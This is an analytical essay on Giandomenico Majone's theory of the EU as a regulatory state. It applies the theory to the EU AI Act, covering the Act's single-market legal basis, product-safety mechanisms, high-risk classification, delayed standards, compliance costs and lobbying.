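# Majone's regulatory state and the EU AI Act as market regulation

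## Majone's theory of the European Union as a regulatory state

A regulatory state acts mainly by making and enforcing rules for markets, rather than by owning industries, planning the economy or spending money. Giandomenico Majone, a professor of public policy at the European University Institute in Florence, brought the term into the study of European politics with *The Rise of the Regulatory State in Europe* (1994). He argued that the European Union has little money to spend or redistribute, so it gains influence by writing rules. His theory bears on the EU AI Act, the Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, because the Act regulates AI largely as a product for sale.

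Three institutions make most EU law. The European Commission, the executive in Brussels, drafts proposals. The Council, made up of national ministers, and the European Parliament, directly elected since 1979, amend and adopt them. The Commission then oversees how the laws are applied. Much of this law serves the single market, in which goods, services, capital and people move freely between member states. Majone's early texts mostly call the Union by its older name, the European Community.

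### What counts as regulation

European scholars of the early 1990s tended to call almost any law or social control "regulation". Majone took a narrower definition from the American sociologist Philip Selznick, for whom regulation is "sustained and focused control" by a public agency over activities that a society values. Such control takes more than a statute. It requires close knowledge of the activity and, eventually, specialised bodies that find facts, write rules and enforce them. Because the activity must also be one that society values, bank supervision counts as regulation but police work against burglary does not. Lodge (2008), in *Regulation, the Regulatory State and European Politics*, a review of the literature that followed, finds the definition of limited use in Europe, where the "public agency" may be anything from a private association to a supranational body.

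For much of the twentieth century, European governments controlled railways, gas and telephones by owning them. Majone treats public ownership as roughly equivalent to American regulation, with similar failures. Politicians and trade unions may capture the managers of a public enterprise, just as a firm may capture its regulator. But governments used nationalised industries to pursue jobs, regional development, technical progress and national security all at once, and these goals often conflicted. Regulation has only one justification, which is to correct market failure. States still controlled the industries after selling them. Britain privatised its utilities and set up new regulators for telecommunications in 1984, gas in 1986, water in 1989 and electricity in 1990.

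Majone turned this contrast into a general scheme in *From the Positive to the Regulatory State* (1997). All modern states redistribute income, try to steady growth and employment, and regulate markets, but the mix varies. The positive state, which prevailed in western Europe after 1945, put redistribution and economic management first.

| | Positive state | Regulatory state |
|---|---|---|
| Main task | Redistribution and economic stabilisation | Correcting market failures |
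| Instrument | Taxing, borrowing, spending | Making rules |
| Object of political conflict | Shares of the budget | Control over rule-making |
| Typical institutions | Parliament, ministries, nationalised firms | Parliamentary committees, independent agencies, tribunals |
| Political accountability | Direct | Indirect |

Majone draws on welfare economics to argue against using regulation to redistribute income. Under certain conditions, competitive markets reach a Pareto-optimal state, in which no change could help one person without harming another. Markets fail when one of those conditions does not hold, as when a firm has a monopoly, buyers lack information, a factory's smoke harms third parties, or nobody supplies a public good such as clean air. A well-made rule can then, in principle, make some people better off and nobody worse off, and experts can look for such a rule. Taking income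 from one group to give to another has no such neutral solution, so Majone assigns that job to social policy, however worthy the aim. He adds that market failure is only an initial reason to intervene, since the intervention may do more harm than the failure itself.

This is a theory of what regulation ought to do, and Majone knew the economist George Stigler's rival account of what it does. Stigler held that industries acquire regulation for their own benefit, which would explain why American governments once controlled prices and entry in trades as competitive as trucking. Majone grants that scholars learned a great deal from Stigler's approach. He replies that market failure still predicts fairly well where regulation begins, for instance in utilities and pollution, and that even selfish groups must defend a rule on its merits. This defence is modest, and his successors did little to test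 it. Lodge finds it puzzling that European researchers showed so little interest in regulatory capture when industry was so close to the founding of EU agencies.

### A small budget and a growing rulebook

In 1990 the Community's budget was almost ECU 47 billion (the ECU was the unit of account before the euro), which was under 1.3 per cent of the Community's gross domestic product and less than 4 per cent of central government spending in the member states. Support for farm markets alone took ECU 26.5 billion. Agriculture, fisheries, regional development, social programmes and aid to developing countries together took over 80 per cent of the budget, and Majone classes these programmes as mostly distributive or redistributive.

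Majone's theory concerns where EU power grows, not what the EU spends its money on. These figures therefore don't contradict it, although a body that spends four-fifths of its budget this way looks more like a small welfare state than a regulator. The budget was small and mostly committed already. Energy, research, technology and nuclear safeguards shared less than ECU 1.8 billion, which was too little to build a European industrial policy on.

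Meanwhile, the Community made more and more rules. The Treaty of Rome, its founding treaty of 1957, did not mention the environment, and the member states gave the Community explicit authority over it only in 1987. By then, by Majone's count, the Community had produced almost 200 environmental measures in two decades. Its annual output grew from one directive in 1969 to 10 directives and decisions in 1975, 20 in 1982 and 24 in 1985, despite budget crises and long periods of pessimism about Europe.

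The budget could not hold back this growth because most of the cost of rules falls on others. A government that builds a hospital pays for it from a budget voted by parliament, but when it orders factories to fit filters, the factories pay, and writing the order costs the government very little by comparison. At EU level, the member states also carry the administrative and political burdens of enforcement. Majone therefore calls the public budget a "soft constraint" on rule makers. National leaders, who were used to thinking of power as taxing and spending, had given the Commission little money because they believed this would limit its power.

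### Why governments let it happen

The low cost of making rules explains how the Commission could regulate so much, but not why it wanted to or why anyone agreed. To explain the Commission's motive, Majone assumes that its officials wanted more influence and, without money, could get it only by widening the scope of their rules. He supports this with a colleague's description of Commission staff as adventurous people who had left safe careers in national ministries, which is suggestive but hardly proof.

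Export firms wanted European rules too. A company that sells in twelve countries would rather meet one standard than twelve, especially if the twelve keep getting stricter at different speeds. American car makers opposed federal emission standards in the early 1960s, but in mid-1965 they began to support them, on condition that the federal standards would override any state rules stricter than California's.

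Majone himself says these motives do not fully explain the delegation. Governments gave up more regulatory power than an integrated market required, and they could have handled problems such as cross-border pollution by agreement. He argues that they delegated because such agreements lack credibility. Suppose several governments promise to fine polluters heavily. Each national regulator knows less about the factories than their owners do, bargains with them over what the law demands, and answers to a government that does not want to burden its own industry. An outsider cannot tell honest enforcement from leniency, so neither the other governments nor the firms believe the promise. Supervision by the Commission makes it more believable, because the Commission deals with firms all over the Community and would lose its reputation with the rest if it were lenient with one. Delegation thus gives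 governments what economists call a credible commitment, a promise that others believe because breaking it would be difficult or damaging for whoever made it.

The evidence for this step is weaker than the reasoning. Majone points to competition policy, where the Commission had taken a stricter line than the British, German and French authorities. But the Commission decides competition cases itself. In most other fields, as Majone assumes in his budget argument, national administrations apply the rules, and they are still tempted to spare domestic firms. In *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, Majone (1998) concedes that the Commission's capacity to monitor is limited and claims only that it is better than what governments can achieve by agreement.

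The last premise is that regulation requires technical expertise, which gives whoever drafts the details a good deal of discretion. Commission officials listen to national experts, academics, industry and campaigners, and then choose whose ideas to adopt. Majone illustrates this with a 1989 directive on the safety of machinery. A British labour inspector had failed to interest his own government in a new approach to risk assessment. He took it to Brussels and drafted the directive's crucial technical annex, and his ideas became European law. In Majone's account, experts have settled the details by the time ministers receive a proposal, and the essentials seldom change.

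### The chemicals directive of 1979

Majone applies his argument to one law, drawing on an earlier comparative study of chemicals policy. A 1967 Community directive covered the classification, packaging and labelling of dangerous substances. Its "Sixth Amendment", adopted in 1979, introduced a Community-wide system for testing new chemicals.

The amendment left member states free to cover more substances than it required. Britain's Health and Safety Commission proposed adding intermediate products, the chemicals formed in the course of making a finished one. The Chemical Industries Association objected that British firms should not carry heavier burdens than the directive placed on their competitors. The association won, so Britain covered only the substances the directive required. German negotiators wanted the Community to specify everyone's obligations in full. More than half of Germany's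 chemical trade went to other Community countries, and differing national rules would have obstructed it.

In 1976 the United States passed the Toxic Substances Control Act without consulting its trading partners, and European exporters feared losing a lucrative market. A common testing system let the Community negotiate as one party, more effectively than any European country could alone. This protected the industry's exports and gave the Commission a role in talks with Washington that it could never have gained through its budget.

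The case supports Majone's claims about export firms and the Commission's ambition. It gives weaker support to his point about credibility, since the governments involved worry more about trade barriers and competitors' costs than about whether their neighbours will enforce the law.

### Regulators whom nobody elected

If regulation is valuable because it outlasts elections, regulators are kept at a distance from voters by design. Majone explains this with public utilities. A water company cannot move its pipes once it has laid them, so a government facing an election may be tempted to hold prices below cost. A company that foresees this will lay too few pipes. A minister's promise not to do this carries little weight, because no parliament can bind the next one. An independent regulator with power over prices makes the promise believable.

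Majone acknowledged that politicians can delegate their powers to regulators but not their legitimacy. He thought regulators should earn their own through procedure, giving reasons for every decision so that courts, journalists and rival experts can check them. The founding treaties already required this of Community institutions when national laws had no general rule of the kind. He wanted the Union to go further and adopt an equivalent of the American Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, with clear rights for outsiders to take part and judges who review the substance of decisions. He also thought politicians should be able to overrule a regulator, but only openly. In Germany, for example, the economics minister may allow a merger that the Federal Cartel Office has forbidden, but rarely does so because the minister must first obtain the opinion of a separate Monopoly Commission.

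If ordinary budgets do not restrain rule makers, a "regulatory budget", an idea Majone took from American economists, might. The political authorities would cap the total cost that rules may impose on the private sector in a given period and divide that amount among the agencies, which would have to compete for their share. Majone admits that nobody can easily estimate those costs. As a more workable substitute, he suggests a clearing-house in the office of the Commission's president, to which each department would submit its planned rules every year.

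Majone uses this theory to answer the complaint that the EU has a "democratic deficit", meaning that its institutions make law without enough control by voters. He argued in 1998 that Europeans supported economic integration but wanted politics to stay national. If so, voters chose not to have a full parliamentary democracy in Brussels, and the deficit is "democratically justified".

### The dispute over winners and losers

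Follesdal and Hix (2006), in *Why There is a Democratic Deficit in the EU*, agree that there is a case for keeping a policy away from majorities if it leaves nobody worse off, but they doubt that many EU policies meet this condition. Court rulings and technical matters such as consumer product standards come close. Interest rates and competition policy are less clear, and spending programmes are plainly redistributive. Most EU law lies somewhere between, because it builds markets and sets the rules for trading in them. Producers who used to have a home market to themselves lose, as do factories that must cut emissions, while part-time workers, for example, gain equal rights.

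Good results would not satisfy them either, because citizens need a way to remove leaders who perform badly. That requires an opposition with rival candidates and a rival programme, which the EU lacks. Voters also form their preferences while parties argue, so experts who decide without that debate cannot know what a majority would have wanted after it. Lodge similarly argues that national regulators make choices about who pays even when setting a price, and that by the 2000s Britain's energy regulator had to weigh competition against social welfare, security of supply and the environment.

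Majone's reply is spread over several texts, some written before the objection. In 1997 he wrote that policies with significant redistributive consequences should stay under the direct control of political executives. A year later he left it to elected politicians to settle conflicts of value, such as an environmental measure that costs jobs. *Is the European Constitutional Settlement Really Successful and Stable?* (October 2006) is addressed to Andrew Moravcsik, the American political scientist whom Follesdal and Hix criticise alongside Majone. In it, Majone called the democratic deficit "largely a pseudo-problem" and wrote that public debate is counterproductive on redistributive issues, citing the endless quarrels over farm policy. Strengthening the Parliament had not helped, since turnout in European elections fell from 63 per cent in 1979 to 45.7 per cent in 2004 as its powers grew.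 He thought it easier to win legitimacy by limiting what the Union does and holding it accountable for results. He kept to this position in *Transaction-cost efficiency and the democratic deficit* (2010), where he faulted the literature for borrowing its remedies from national practice.

Majone agrees with Follesdal and Hix that redistribution needs elected politicians. They conclude that the EU needs party competition of its own because its rules already redistribute, while he concludes that it should do less. Follesdal and Hix had anticipated his position, writing that it was either implausible or required a "drastic reversal" of powers to the member states. Their account better describes the EU as it stands. Even the chemicals directive had losers, namely the British regulators who wanted wider protection and whoever would have benefited from it.

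### From deficit to "default"

Majone became more critical of the Union during the euro crisis, but he had begun to change his mind before it. In *The European Union's Democratic and Other Deficits* (2010), a 2008 conference paper revised in April 2009, he describes integration as an elite project that never won over most citizens. He also complains that European leaders can make empty promises because there is no opposition at EU level to punish them. Follesdal and Hix had already made nearly the same argument.

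Majone's harshest verdict is in *From Regulatory State to a Democratic Default* (2014). He recalls that in 1996 he had thought the democratic character of the member states was enough to legitimate the Community's limited powers. Those powers then expanded, the Commission took on many tasks besides regulation, and its performance became hard to judge by any single measure. He dates his change of mind to a 2005 book, but the texts do not quite support this. In 1998 he had already denied that democratic member states could by themselves legitimate the Commission, and in 2006, citing the 2005 book, he was still writing of a pseudo-problem.

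The crisis added control over national budgets. Under the new rules, eurozone governments had to send their spending plans to the Commission and the other finance ministers by 15 October, and the Commission gave its opinion before 30 November. National parliaments then had about a month to pass the budget. Majone also cites reports that in 2011 Ireland's budget plans reached the German parliament's finance committee before the Irish parliament had seen them. In his theory, taxing and spending are the core of democratic politics, and now unelected officials and ministers from other countries were supervising them. He feared that the democratic deficit would become a "default", a total loss of democratic legitimacy. Dawson and Maricut-Akbik later described the result as a "para-regulatory state", in which the EU regulates in redistributive fields close to the core of state power but still accounts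 for itself through procedure, as if it were setting technical standards.

Through all this, Majone kept his explanation of why EU rules grow. In the 2014 article he repeats that national governments and firms bear the costs of what Brussels decides, but he had come to see this as a fault. People use free goods wastefully, he writes, so European rules are often more numerous and detailed than their benefits could reasonably be expected to justify. By then he thought the Union could plausibly become a "club of clubs", in which smaller groups of like-minded states agree on common rules for the matters they care about.

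## How the AI Act regulates AI as a product

The EU can legislate only where the member states have given it the power in the treaties. No treaty article gives it a general power to pass laws that protect fundamental rights such as privacy or equal treatment. The Charter of Fundamental Rights binds the EU's institutions, but under Article 51 of the Charter it gives them no new powers. The Commission therefore chose Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union as the legal basis for the AI Act. That article allows laws that harmonise national rules to make the single market work.

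### What Article 114 allows

The limits of this article come from a case about tobacco advertising. In 1998 the Parliament and the Council banned nearly all tobacco advertising and sponsorship. The treaty expressly ruled out harmonising national laws to protect health, so they relied on the single-market article, then numbered 100a. Germany sued, arguing that the ban was a health law with hardly any bearing on trade. It said that fewer than 5 per cent of magazines crossed a border, and that the only advertising still allowed, at the point of sale, made up 2 per cent of the industry's advertising budget.

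In *Germany v Parliament and Council* (2000), the Court of Justice of the European Union annulled the whole directive. It held that the article gives no general power to regulate the market. A law based on it must genuinely aim to improve how the market works, by removing either obstacles to trade or appreciable distortions of competition. An abstract risk to trade and differences between national laws are not enough. The legislature may act against future obstacles, but only if they are likely.

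A ban on tobacco advertising in magazines could have passed this test, because member states were tightening their rules and one of them would probably have stopped foreign magazines at the border eventually. But banning advertisements on posters, parasols and ashtrays did not help trade. The directive also let member states impose stricter rules, so products that met its own rules were not guaranteed free circulation.

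The Court added that once a law meets these conditions, health may be a decisive factor in what it requires. By the same reasoning, a market law may protect fundamental rights, as long as it really serves the market. The preamble to the AI Act follows this logic closely. It states that national AI laws could fragment the market, and it bars member states from restricting AI systems unless the Act allows them to.

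The Act restricts how police may use remote biometric identification (such as live face recognition), biometric categorisation and predictions that a particular person will commit a crime. Unlike the rest of the Act, these rules are based on Article 16, the treaty's data-protection article, because they concern the use of personal data more than the sale of a product.

### The common system of product law

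The Act takes its main mechanisms from the New Legislative Framework, the system of product law that the EU adopted in 2008. The framework updated an approach from the 1980s, and the 1989 machinery directive that Majone used as an example was an early case of that approach. Pouget argues in *Institutional Context*, a guide to the Act for readers new to the EU, that nobody can properly understand the Act without this background.

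The system works the same way for toys, lifts and medical devices. First the law sets essential requirements, which state the result a product must achieve but not the technical detail. A toy, for instance, must not choke a small child. The Commission then asks the European standards bodies to supply the detail. For most products these are CEN and CENELEC, private associations of national standards institutes. Their toy standard describes a small test cylinder, and a loose part that fits inside it is too small for a young child's toy.

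Once the Commission cites such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard. A manufacturer that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, so authorities must assume that the product meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. Manufacturers may use another method, but they usually have to prove it is at least as good. Pouget writes that this is often not worth the trouble.

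Before the product goes on sale, somebody must check it against the law. For lower-risk products, the manufacturer usually does this conformity assessment itself. For others, it must hire a notified body, a testing organisation approved by a member state. The manufacturer then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. It may then sell the product anywhere in the single market without asking each country for permission. National market surveillance authorities inspect products already on sale. They can remove those that break the law and those that comply but turn out to be dangerous.

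### Which AI systems are high-risk

The European Commission's *AI Act*, its public guide to the law, sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. The top level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The ninth is using AI to make sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added this ban, which has applied since 2 December 2026. Two levels down, some systems have only transparency duties. For example, a chatbot must let people know they are talking to a machine. Most AI falls into the lowest level and has no new duties. General-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, have a separate chapter in the law.

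The product rules apply to the second level, high-risk AI systems. A system can become high-risk in two ways:

- Through Annex I, which lists existing EU product laws. The AI must be a product under one of these laws or a safety component of such a product, and that law must already require an outside body to assess the product.
- Through Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas, among them biometrics, education, employment, credit, policing and the courts. Here the AI need not be part of any physical product.

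Most of the political difficulty lies in Annex III, which covers uses such as grading exams and screening benefit claims. A system used for these purposes may treat people unfairly without malfunctioning, whereas engineers know how to test for the ways a faulty lift injures people.

### Recruitment software from design to withdrawal

Suppose a company in Lisbon wants to sell software that reads job applications and ranks the candidates. It must first classify the product. Point 4(a) of Annex III lists recruitment tools among the high-risk uses. A provider (the Act's term for whoever develops a system and markets it under its own name) can avoid the high-risk rules if its system does only a narrow, preparatory task, but not if the system profiles people. Ranking applicants by their personal histories is profiling, so this software is high-risk.

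Whether an AI system is high-risk under Annex III depends on the purpose its provider intends. Under draft Commission guidelines, summarised in Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems*, a system whose intended purpose matches none of the listed uses cannot be high-risk under that annex. But an employer who turns a general writing assistant into a tool for ranking applicants changes its purpose, and so becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties.

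Articles 9 to 15 set the essential requirements, and Article 17 also requires a quality management system. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists the main standards meant to supply the detail.

| Article | What the company must do | Main standard |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and reduce them to an acceptable level | Draft on risk management |
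| 10 | Use relevant and representative data, and look for bias | Drafts on data quality and on bias |
| 11 | Write technical documentation before sale | None of its own |
| 12 | Make the software keep automatic logs | Draft on logging, transparency and oversight |
| 13 | Tell employers how to use it and where it is unreliable | Same draft |
| 14 | Design it so that a person can understand and override its rankings | Same draft |
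| 15 | Achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Drafts on accuracy and robustness, and on cybersecurity |
| 17 | Run a quality management system | EN 18286, complete |

To find out whether the software marks down applicants from an ethnic minority, the company may need to know who belongs to one, but EU data-protection law normally forbids it to process such information. The Act makes an exception for finding and correcting bias, on strict conditions. The company may use the data only if other data, including artificial data, would not be enough. It may not pass the data on, and it must delete them once it has corrected the bias.

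The company then assesses its own product. It checks its quality system against Article 17, compares its technical documentation with the requirements, and confirms that it developed the software as the documentation describes. No outsider has to read the documentation before the product goes on sale. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems currently involve outside bodies, according to the preamble of the amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

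If the software passes, the company signs the declaration of conformity and keeps it for ten years. It adds a CE mark, which may be digital, and registers the product in an EU database. It can then sell the software to employers in all 27 member states. The employers must also assign competent people to oversee the software and tell applicants that it is in use.

If a rejected applicant complains that the software ranks women below equally qualified men, the market surveillance authority can demand the documentation and, under certain conditions, the source code. If it finds a breach, it orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall the software, with a deadline of at most 15 working days. If the company does nothing, the authority can ban the product from its national market and must then inform the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within three months,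 the ban counts as justified and the other countries must act against the product too. The company also risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

A national authority would normally handle all this. But if the company had built the software on its own general-purpose model, or if the tool were part of a very large online platform, the provider would answer to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Digital Omnibus gives the Office exclusive responsibility for such systems and the power to inspect premises and impose fines.

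The EU's medical devices law already covers software that looks for tumours in medical scans, and generally requires a notified body to assess it. The AI Act's requirements become part of that assessment, so one outside body checks the software against both laws before any hospital can buy it.

An AI system that sorts millions of job applicants can thus go on sale with less outside scrutiny than one that reads scans in a few clinics. In the Act's preamble, the legislature explained that it limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase" because professional certifiers had experience with product safety, while the Annex III uses carry different kinds of risk. This reason concerns who was available to do the checking, so it is not evidence that recruitment software is safer.

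### Missing standards and postponed rules

None of the high-risk duties applies yet, mainly because the standards are late. According to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, the Commission requested the standards from CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, a year before the Act was final. The two bodies missed the first deadline, in April 2025. That June, the Commission revised its request and extended the deadline to August, which they also missed. In early 2026, Nannini and colleagues found that only one of the seven main drafts, on quality management, had gone through public consultation. The other six were still confidential working papers.

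That first standard, EN 18286, came out in July 2026. It gave no presumption of conformity until the Commission cited it in the Official Journal, which Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates to 14 October. The standard mainly serves Article 17, so the Lisbon company could use it to show that it organises its work properly, but not that its software treats applicants fairly. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) therefore oversells it by claiming that "This standard changes everything". The European Parliament briefing lists the other standards as still in development.

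By then the legislature had postponed the rules through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the EU's Official Journal dates to 8 July 2026, although the Parliament's briefing gives 29 May. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties for Annex III systems were due to begin. Those duties now start on 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. The duties for AI in Annex I products start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. According to the preamble, the rules were delayed because standards were missing and member states had been slow to set up their supervisory authorities.

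The delay has a lasting effect because the Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market when its requirements take effect, until their design changes significantly. If the Lisbon company launches its software in November 2027, it can keep selling that version without meeting Articles 9 to 15. Systems meant for public authorities lose this exemption in August 2030. Companies revise software often, so many products will probably lose the exemption sooner, but it still gives providers a reason to launch early and change little.

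The lawyer Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act overregulates, calls the Omnibus's changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and writes that Brussels only gave itself more time. This is nearly right for the recruitment company, because Articles 9 to 15 are almost the same apart from simpler paperwork for small and medium-sized firms. Machinery makers gain more, because the Omnibus takes their products out of most of the Act and requires the Commission to add equivalent AI rules to machinery law by August 2028. The new ban and the AI Office's new powers are also substantive.

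### Who writes the standards

Article 9 requires the company to reduce the remaining risk to a level it judges "acceptable", and Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Neither article gives a number. If software shortlists 30 per cent of male applicants and 25 per cent of equally qualified women, somebody must decide how to measure the gap and whether it is tolerable, which is as much a political question as a technical one. The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius warned in 2021, when the Act was still a proposal, that much of the real rule-making would take place in the standards bodies, which are private and know little about fundamental rights.

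The committee is Joint Technical Committee 21 of CEN and CENELEC. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against business lobbying, reported that more than half of its 143 members worked for companies or consultancies. Civil society had far fewer seats. Membership figures don't establish whose wording was adopted, and technical committees need people who build the products. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) credits ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, with contributing to EN 18286 from the beginning. But ANEC is one organisation, and taking part in many long technical meetings takes a much smaller share of a large company's resources than of a charity's.

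Defenders of the system answer that standards are optional and that public institutions have the final say. The Commission assesses each standard and can refuse to cite it. If the standards bodies fail to produce a standard, the Commission may write "common specifications" with the same legal effect. The Court of Justice ruled in *James Elliott Construction* (2016) that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that it can therefore interpret them. In 2024 it held that the public has an interest in reading them free of charge, after the Commission had refused access to several toy safety standards.

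The Commission's check is a stronger part of this answer than the claim that standards are optional. A provider of biometric identification software, for example, may assess itself only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications in full. Otherwise it must go to a notified body. The Omnibus keeps a similar condition for manufacturers whose product law lets them avoid outside assessment by following standards. The delay also counts against the claim, because the legislature would have had much less reason to postpone the law until the standards were ready if companies could easily have complied without them.

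## How far the AI Act fits Majone's theory

Majone described the EU as a body that acts mainly through rules for markets, and he advised it to use those rules only to correct market failures. For the most part, the AI Act fits his description but not his advice. Majone's 1994 article does not discuss AI, so applying it to the Act is an inference from the Act's history.

### The danger of 27 different laws

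When the European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, it warned of diverging national rules. Its *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) sets out a chain of problems. AI systems can endanger safety and fundamental rights, and authorities find them hard to check. As a result, companies are unsure of the law, customers distrust the technology, and national authorities step in "to mitigate possible externalities", which could fragment the single market. Externalities are harms to third parties, so the Commission was describing a market failure in much the same terms as Majone.

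The Commission's single-market argument is limited evidence of its motives, because a law based on Article 114 must serve the single market and the Commission had to argue this way regardless. Its summary also names no national AI law that was already obstructing trade. The argument may still describe what the Act does. *Legal Imaginations of the AI Act*, a 2026 article in the *Common Market Law Review*, suggests that the Act's main effect is to displace the member states' power to regulate AI. Companies would then gain from a single rulebook even where it imposes few requirements on them.

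### Who pays

Majone's budget argument fits the Act better. The European Commission estimated that compliance would cost between €100 million and €500 million in total by 2025, or up to 4–5 per cent of investment in high-risk AI. Verification could add another 2–5 per cent. The businesses and public bodies that develop or use high-risk systems would pay these costs. Each member state would need between one and 25 full-time staff for supervision. The Commission's digital department expected to spend €0.76 million a year on staff, or €3.8 million over five years, according to the budget statement in EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2021)206* (2021). Even the lowest estimate of compliance costs is about 26 times that five-year staff cost.

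For each high-risk application, businesses would pay €6,000–7,000 once and €5,000–8,000 a year to meet the requirements, plus €3,000–7,500 to verify compliance. These figures appear in a table published with the opinion of the European Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence*. The Board checks the quality of impact assessments, and it gave an early version of the one for the AI Act a negative opinion.

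The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank close to the technology industry, warned that a small business might pay up to €400,000 for one product. CEPS (2021), a research institute in Brussels, replied that this was far too high and that the Center had counted whole sectors as high-risk when the proposal covered only particular uses. Nobody can measure the real cost yet, because the high-risk duties start in December 2027 at the earliest. But both sides agree that companies will bear the cost, and disagree only about how much it will be. The Commission's own costs must have grown since 2021, because the legislature later made it responsible for supervising general-purpose models.

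### What companies wanted

In Majone's account, export firms prefer one European rule to many national ones. It is harder to show that large AI companies asked for a single rule. In the consultation before the proposal, most businesses agreed that the law had gaps or that new legislation was needed, but the majority was smaller than in other groups. Companies interviewed for *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025) valued a common framework and a level playing field, but the Act had passed by then.

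During the negotiations, large companies mostly fought over how strict the rules would be. Between 2020 and 2024, 427 organisations lobbied on the Act in 1,111 meetings with members of the Parliament and commissioners' staff, according to a count cited in *The European Union's Approach to Strategic Technology Governance* (Vanhoonacker, Christiansen and Lucenti, 2026). In June 2023, 150 companies, including Airbus, Renault and Siemens, signed an open letter warning that heavy rules for the models behind generative AI would damage Europe's competitiveness. Google, Microsoft and the European developers Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha successfully lobbied to keep general-purpose AI largely free of human rights checks.

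This lobbying does not refute Majone's theory, because a company can want rules to be both light and uniform. But it is very different from that of the American car makers of 1965, who backed federal standards to escape stricter state ones.

### The Commission's part

National leaders took the first formal step in October 2017, when they invited the Commission, through the European Council, to put forward a European approach to AI, as Krarup and Horst (2023) recount in *European artificial intelligence policy as digital single market making*. Twenty-four member states and Norway signed a declaration on AI in 2018. Commission officials may have sought the European Council's invitation themselves, but official documents would probably not show it.

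From then on, the Commission behaved much as Majone would expect. It appointed 52 experts to advise it and received 1,215 contributions to an online consultation. It compared five options, ranging from a voluntary label to mandatory rules for all AI, and chose mandatory rules for high-risk uses only, with voluntary codes for the rest. Industry and public authorities agreed with limiting the rules this way, while citizens and civil society were more likely to object.

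Majone also thought that the essentials of a proposal seldom change once ministers receive it, but the AI Act proposal changed a great deal. The legislature added a chapter on general-purpose models and, after criticism of the draft from data protection regulators and others, several provisions on fundamental rights. Kaminski and Selbst, in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, call the final law "a complicated Frankenstein".

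The Act gives only limited support to Majone's idea that governments delegate to make their promises credible. National bodies still enforce most of the Act, and they differ widely. By late 2024, Italy had proposed its cybersecurity agency to enforce the Act, Luxembourg and Malta had proposed their data protection authorities, and Poland and Romania had proposed new bodies. Kaminski and Selbst expect national bodies to apply the Act unevenly, which is the problem delegation is meant to solve.

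### AI policy as market-making

Krarup and Horst tried to explain how EU policy could promote both free markets and ethical AI, which other researchers had tended to treat as conflicting aims. They searched the EU's legal database, which goes back to 1977, and found some 1,500 documents that mentioned artificial intelligence. The number rose from an average of 3.3 a year until 2014 to 529 in 2021. The word "market", and even the narrower "single market", appeared alongside AI much more often than "ethics" did. When they grouped the subject keywords attached to the documents, market themes appeared in several of the largest groups.

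They then read 27 documents from 2015 to 2021 closely, looking for tensions and contradictions. The Commission rarely presented ethics and markets as a trade-off. In 2018, for example, it argued that strong data protection creates the trust the data economy needs to reach its potential. It also presented ethics as a possible competitive advantage for European companies. Krarup and Horst conclude that single-market integration is a "structuring principle" of EU policy on AI, and that policymakers see it as compatible with ethics.

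The close reading is stronger evidence than the word counts, because "single market" is a stock phrase in EU documents and the study does not compare documents on AI with documents on other subjects. Its material also ends in 2021, before the Parliament and the Council reworked the Act.

Krarup and Horst do not cite Majone. They attribute the Commission's reliance on the market to its treaty powers and to the usefulness of a vague idea that governments with different interests can all support. Majone's explanation is the small budget. The two explanations are compatible, but evidence for one does not prove the other.

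*European artificial intelligence "trusted throughout the world"* (Paul, 2024) uses policy documents and expert interviews to explain why the Commission was so attracted to sorting AI by risk. According to the University of Bergen, where Paul is a professor, the experts came from the Commission and its advisory group on AI. Paul argues that the risk categories help to create the market they regulate. By banning some uses and promising tight control of others, the Commission can present European AI as a trusted brand and compete with the United States and China.

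Paul uses Cultural Political Economy, which examines how ideas and categories shape an economy, rather than Majone's theory. The findings support Majone's description of a Union that gains influence by making markets. They fit poorly with his picture of regulators as experts solving problems, because Paul finds that expert problem-solving does not fully explain the Commission's choice. If the risk categories partly serve to sell European AI, the border between high-risk and ordinary systems need not follow the size of the harm.

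### What the product model leaves out

Other scholars give fundamental rights a larger place. In *The EU AI Act*, Almada and Petit (2025) describe the Act as a hybrid of two legal traditions, product safety and fundamental rights. They warn that combining the two can fail if the structural differences between them are ignored. They also discuss the "regulatory lens", the idea that a legal framework affects which problems regulators notice, and path dependence, the tendency of institutions to keep working as they were first designed to.

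Kaminski and Selbst ask what is lost when the law treats AI systems as products rather than as bureaucratic processes. Suppose a city uses software to decide which benefit claims to investigate. As a product, the software must be accurate, well documented and fit for its purpose. But the city also uses it to govern, so claimants may ask whether the city is allowed to treat them this way, what its reasons were and how they can appeal. Product law hardly addresses these questions.

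Product law also tolerates some harm, whereas EU rights law normally asks whether someone violated a right, not how much measurable damage followed.

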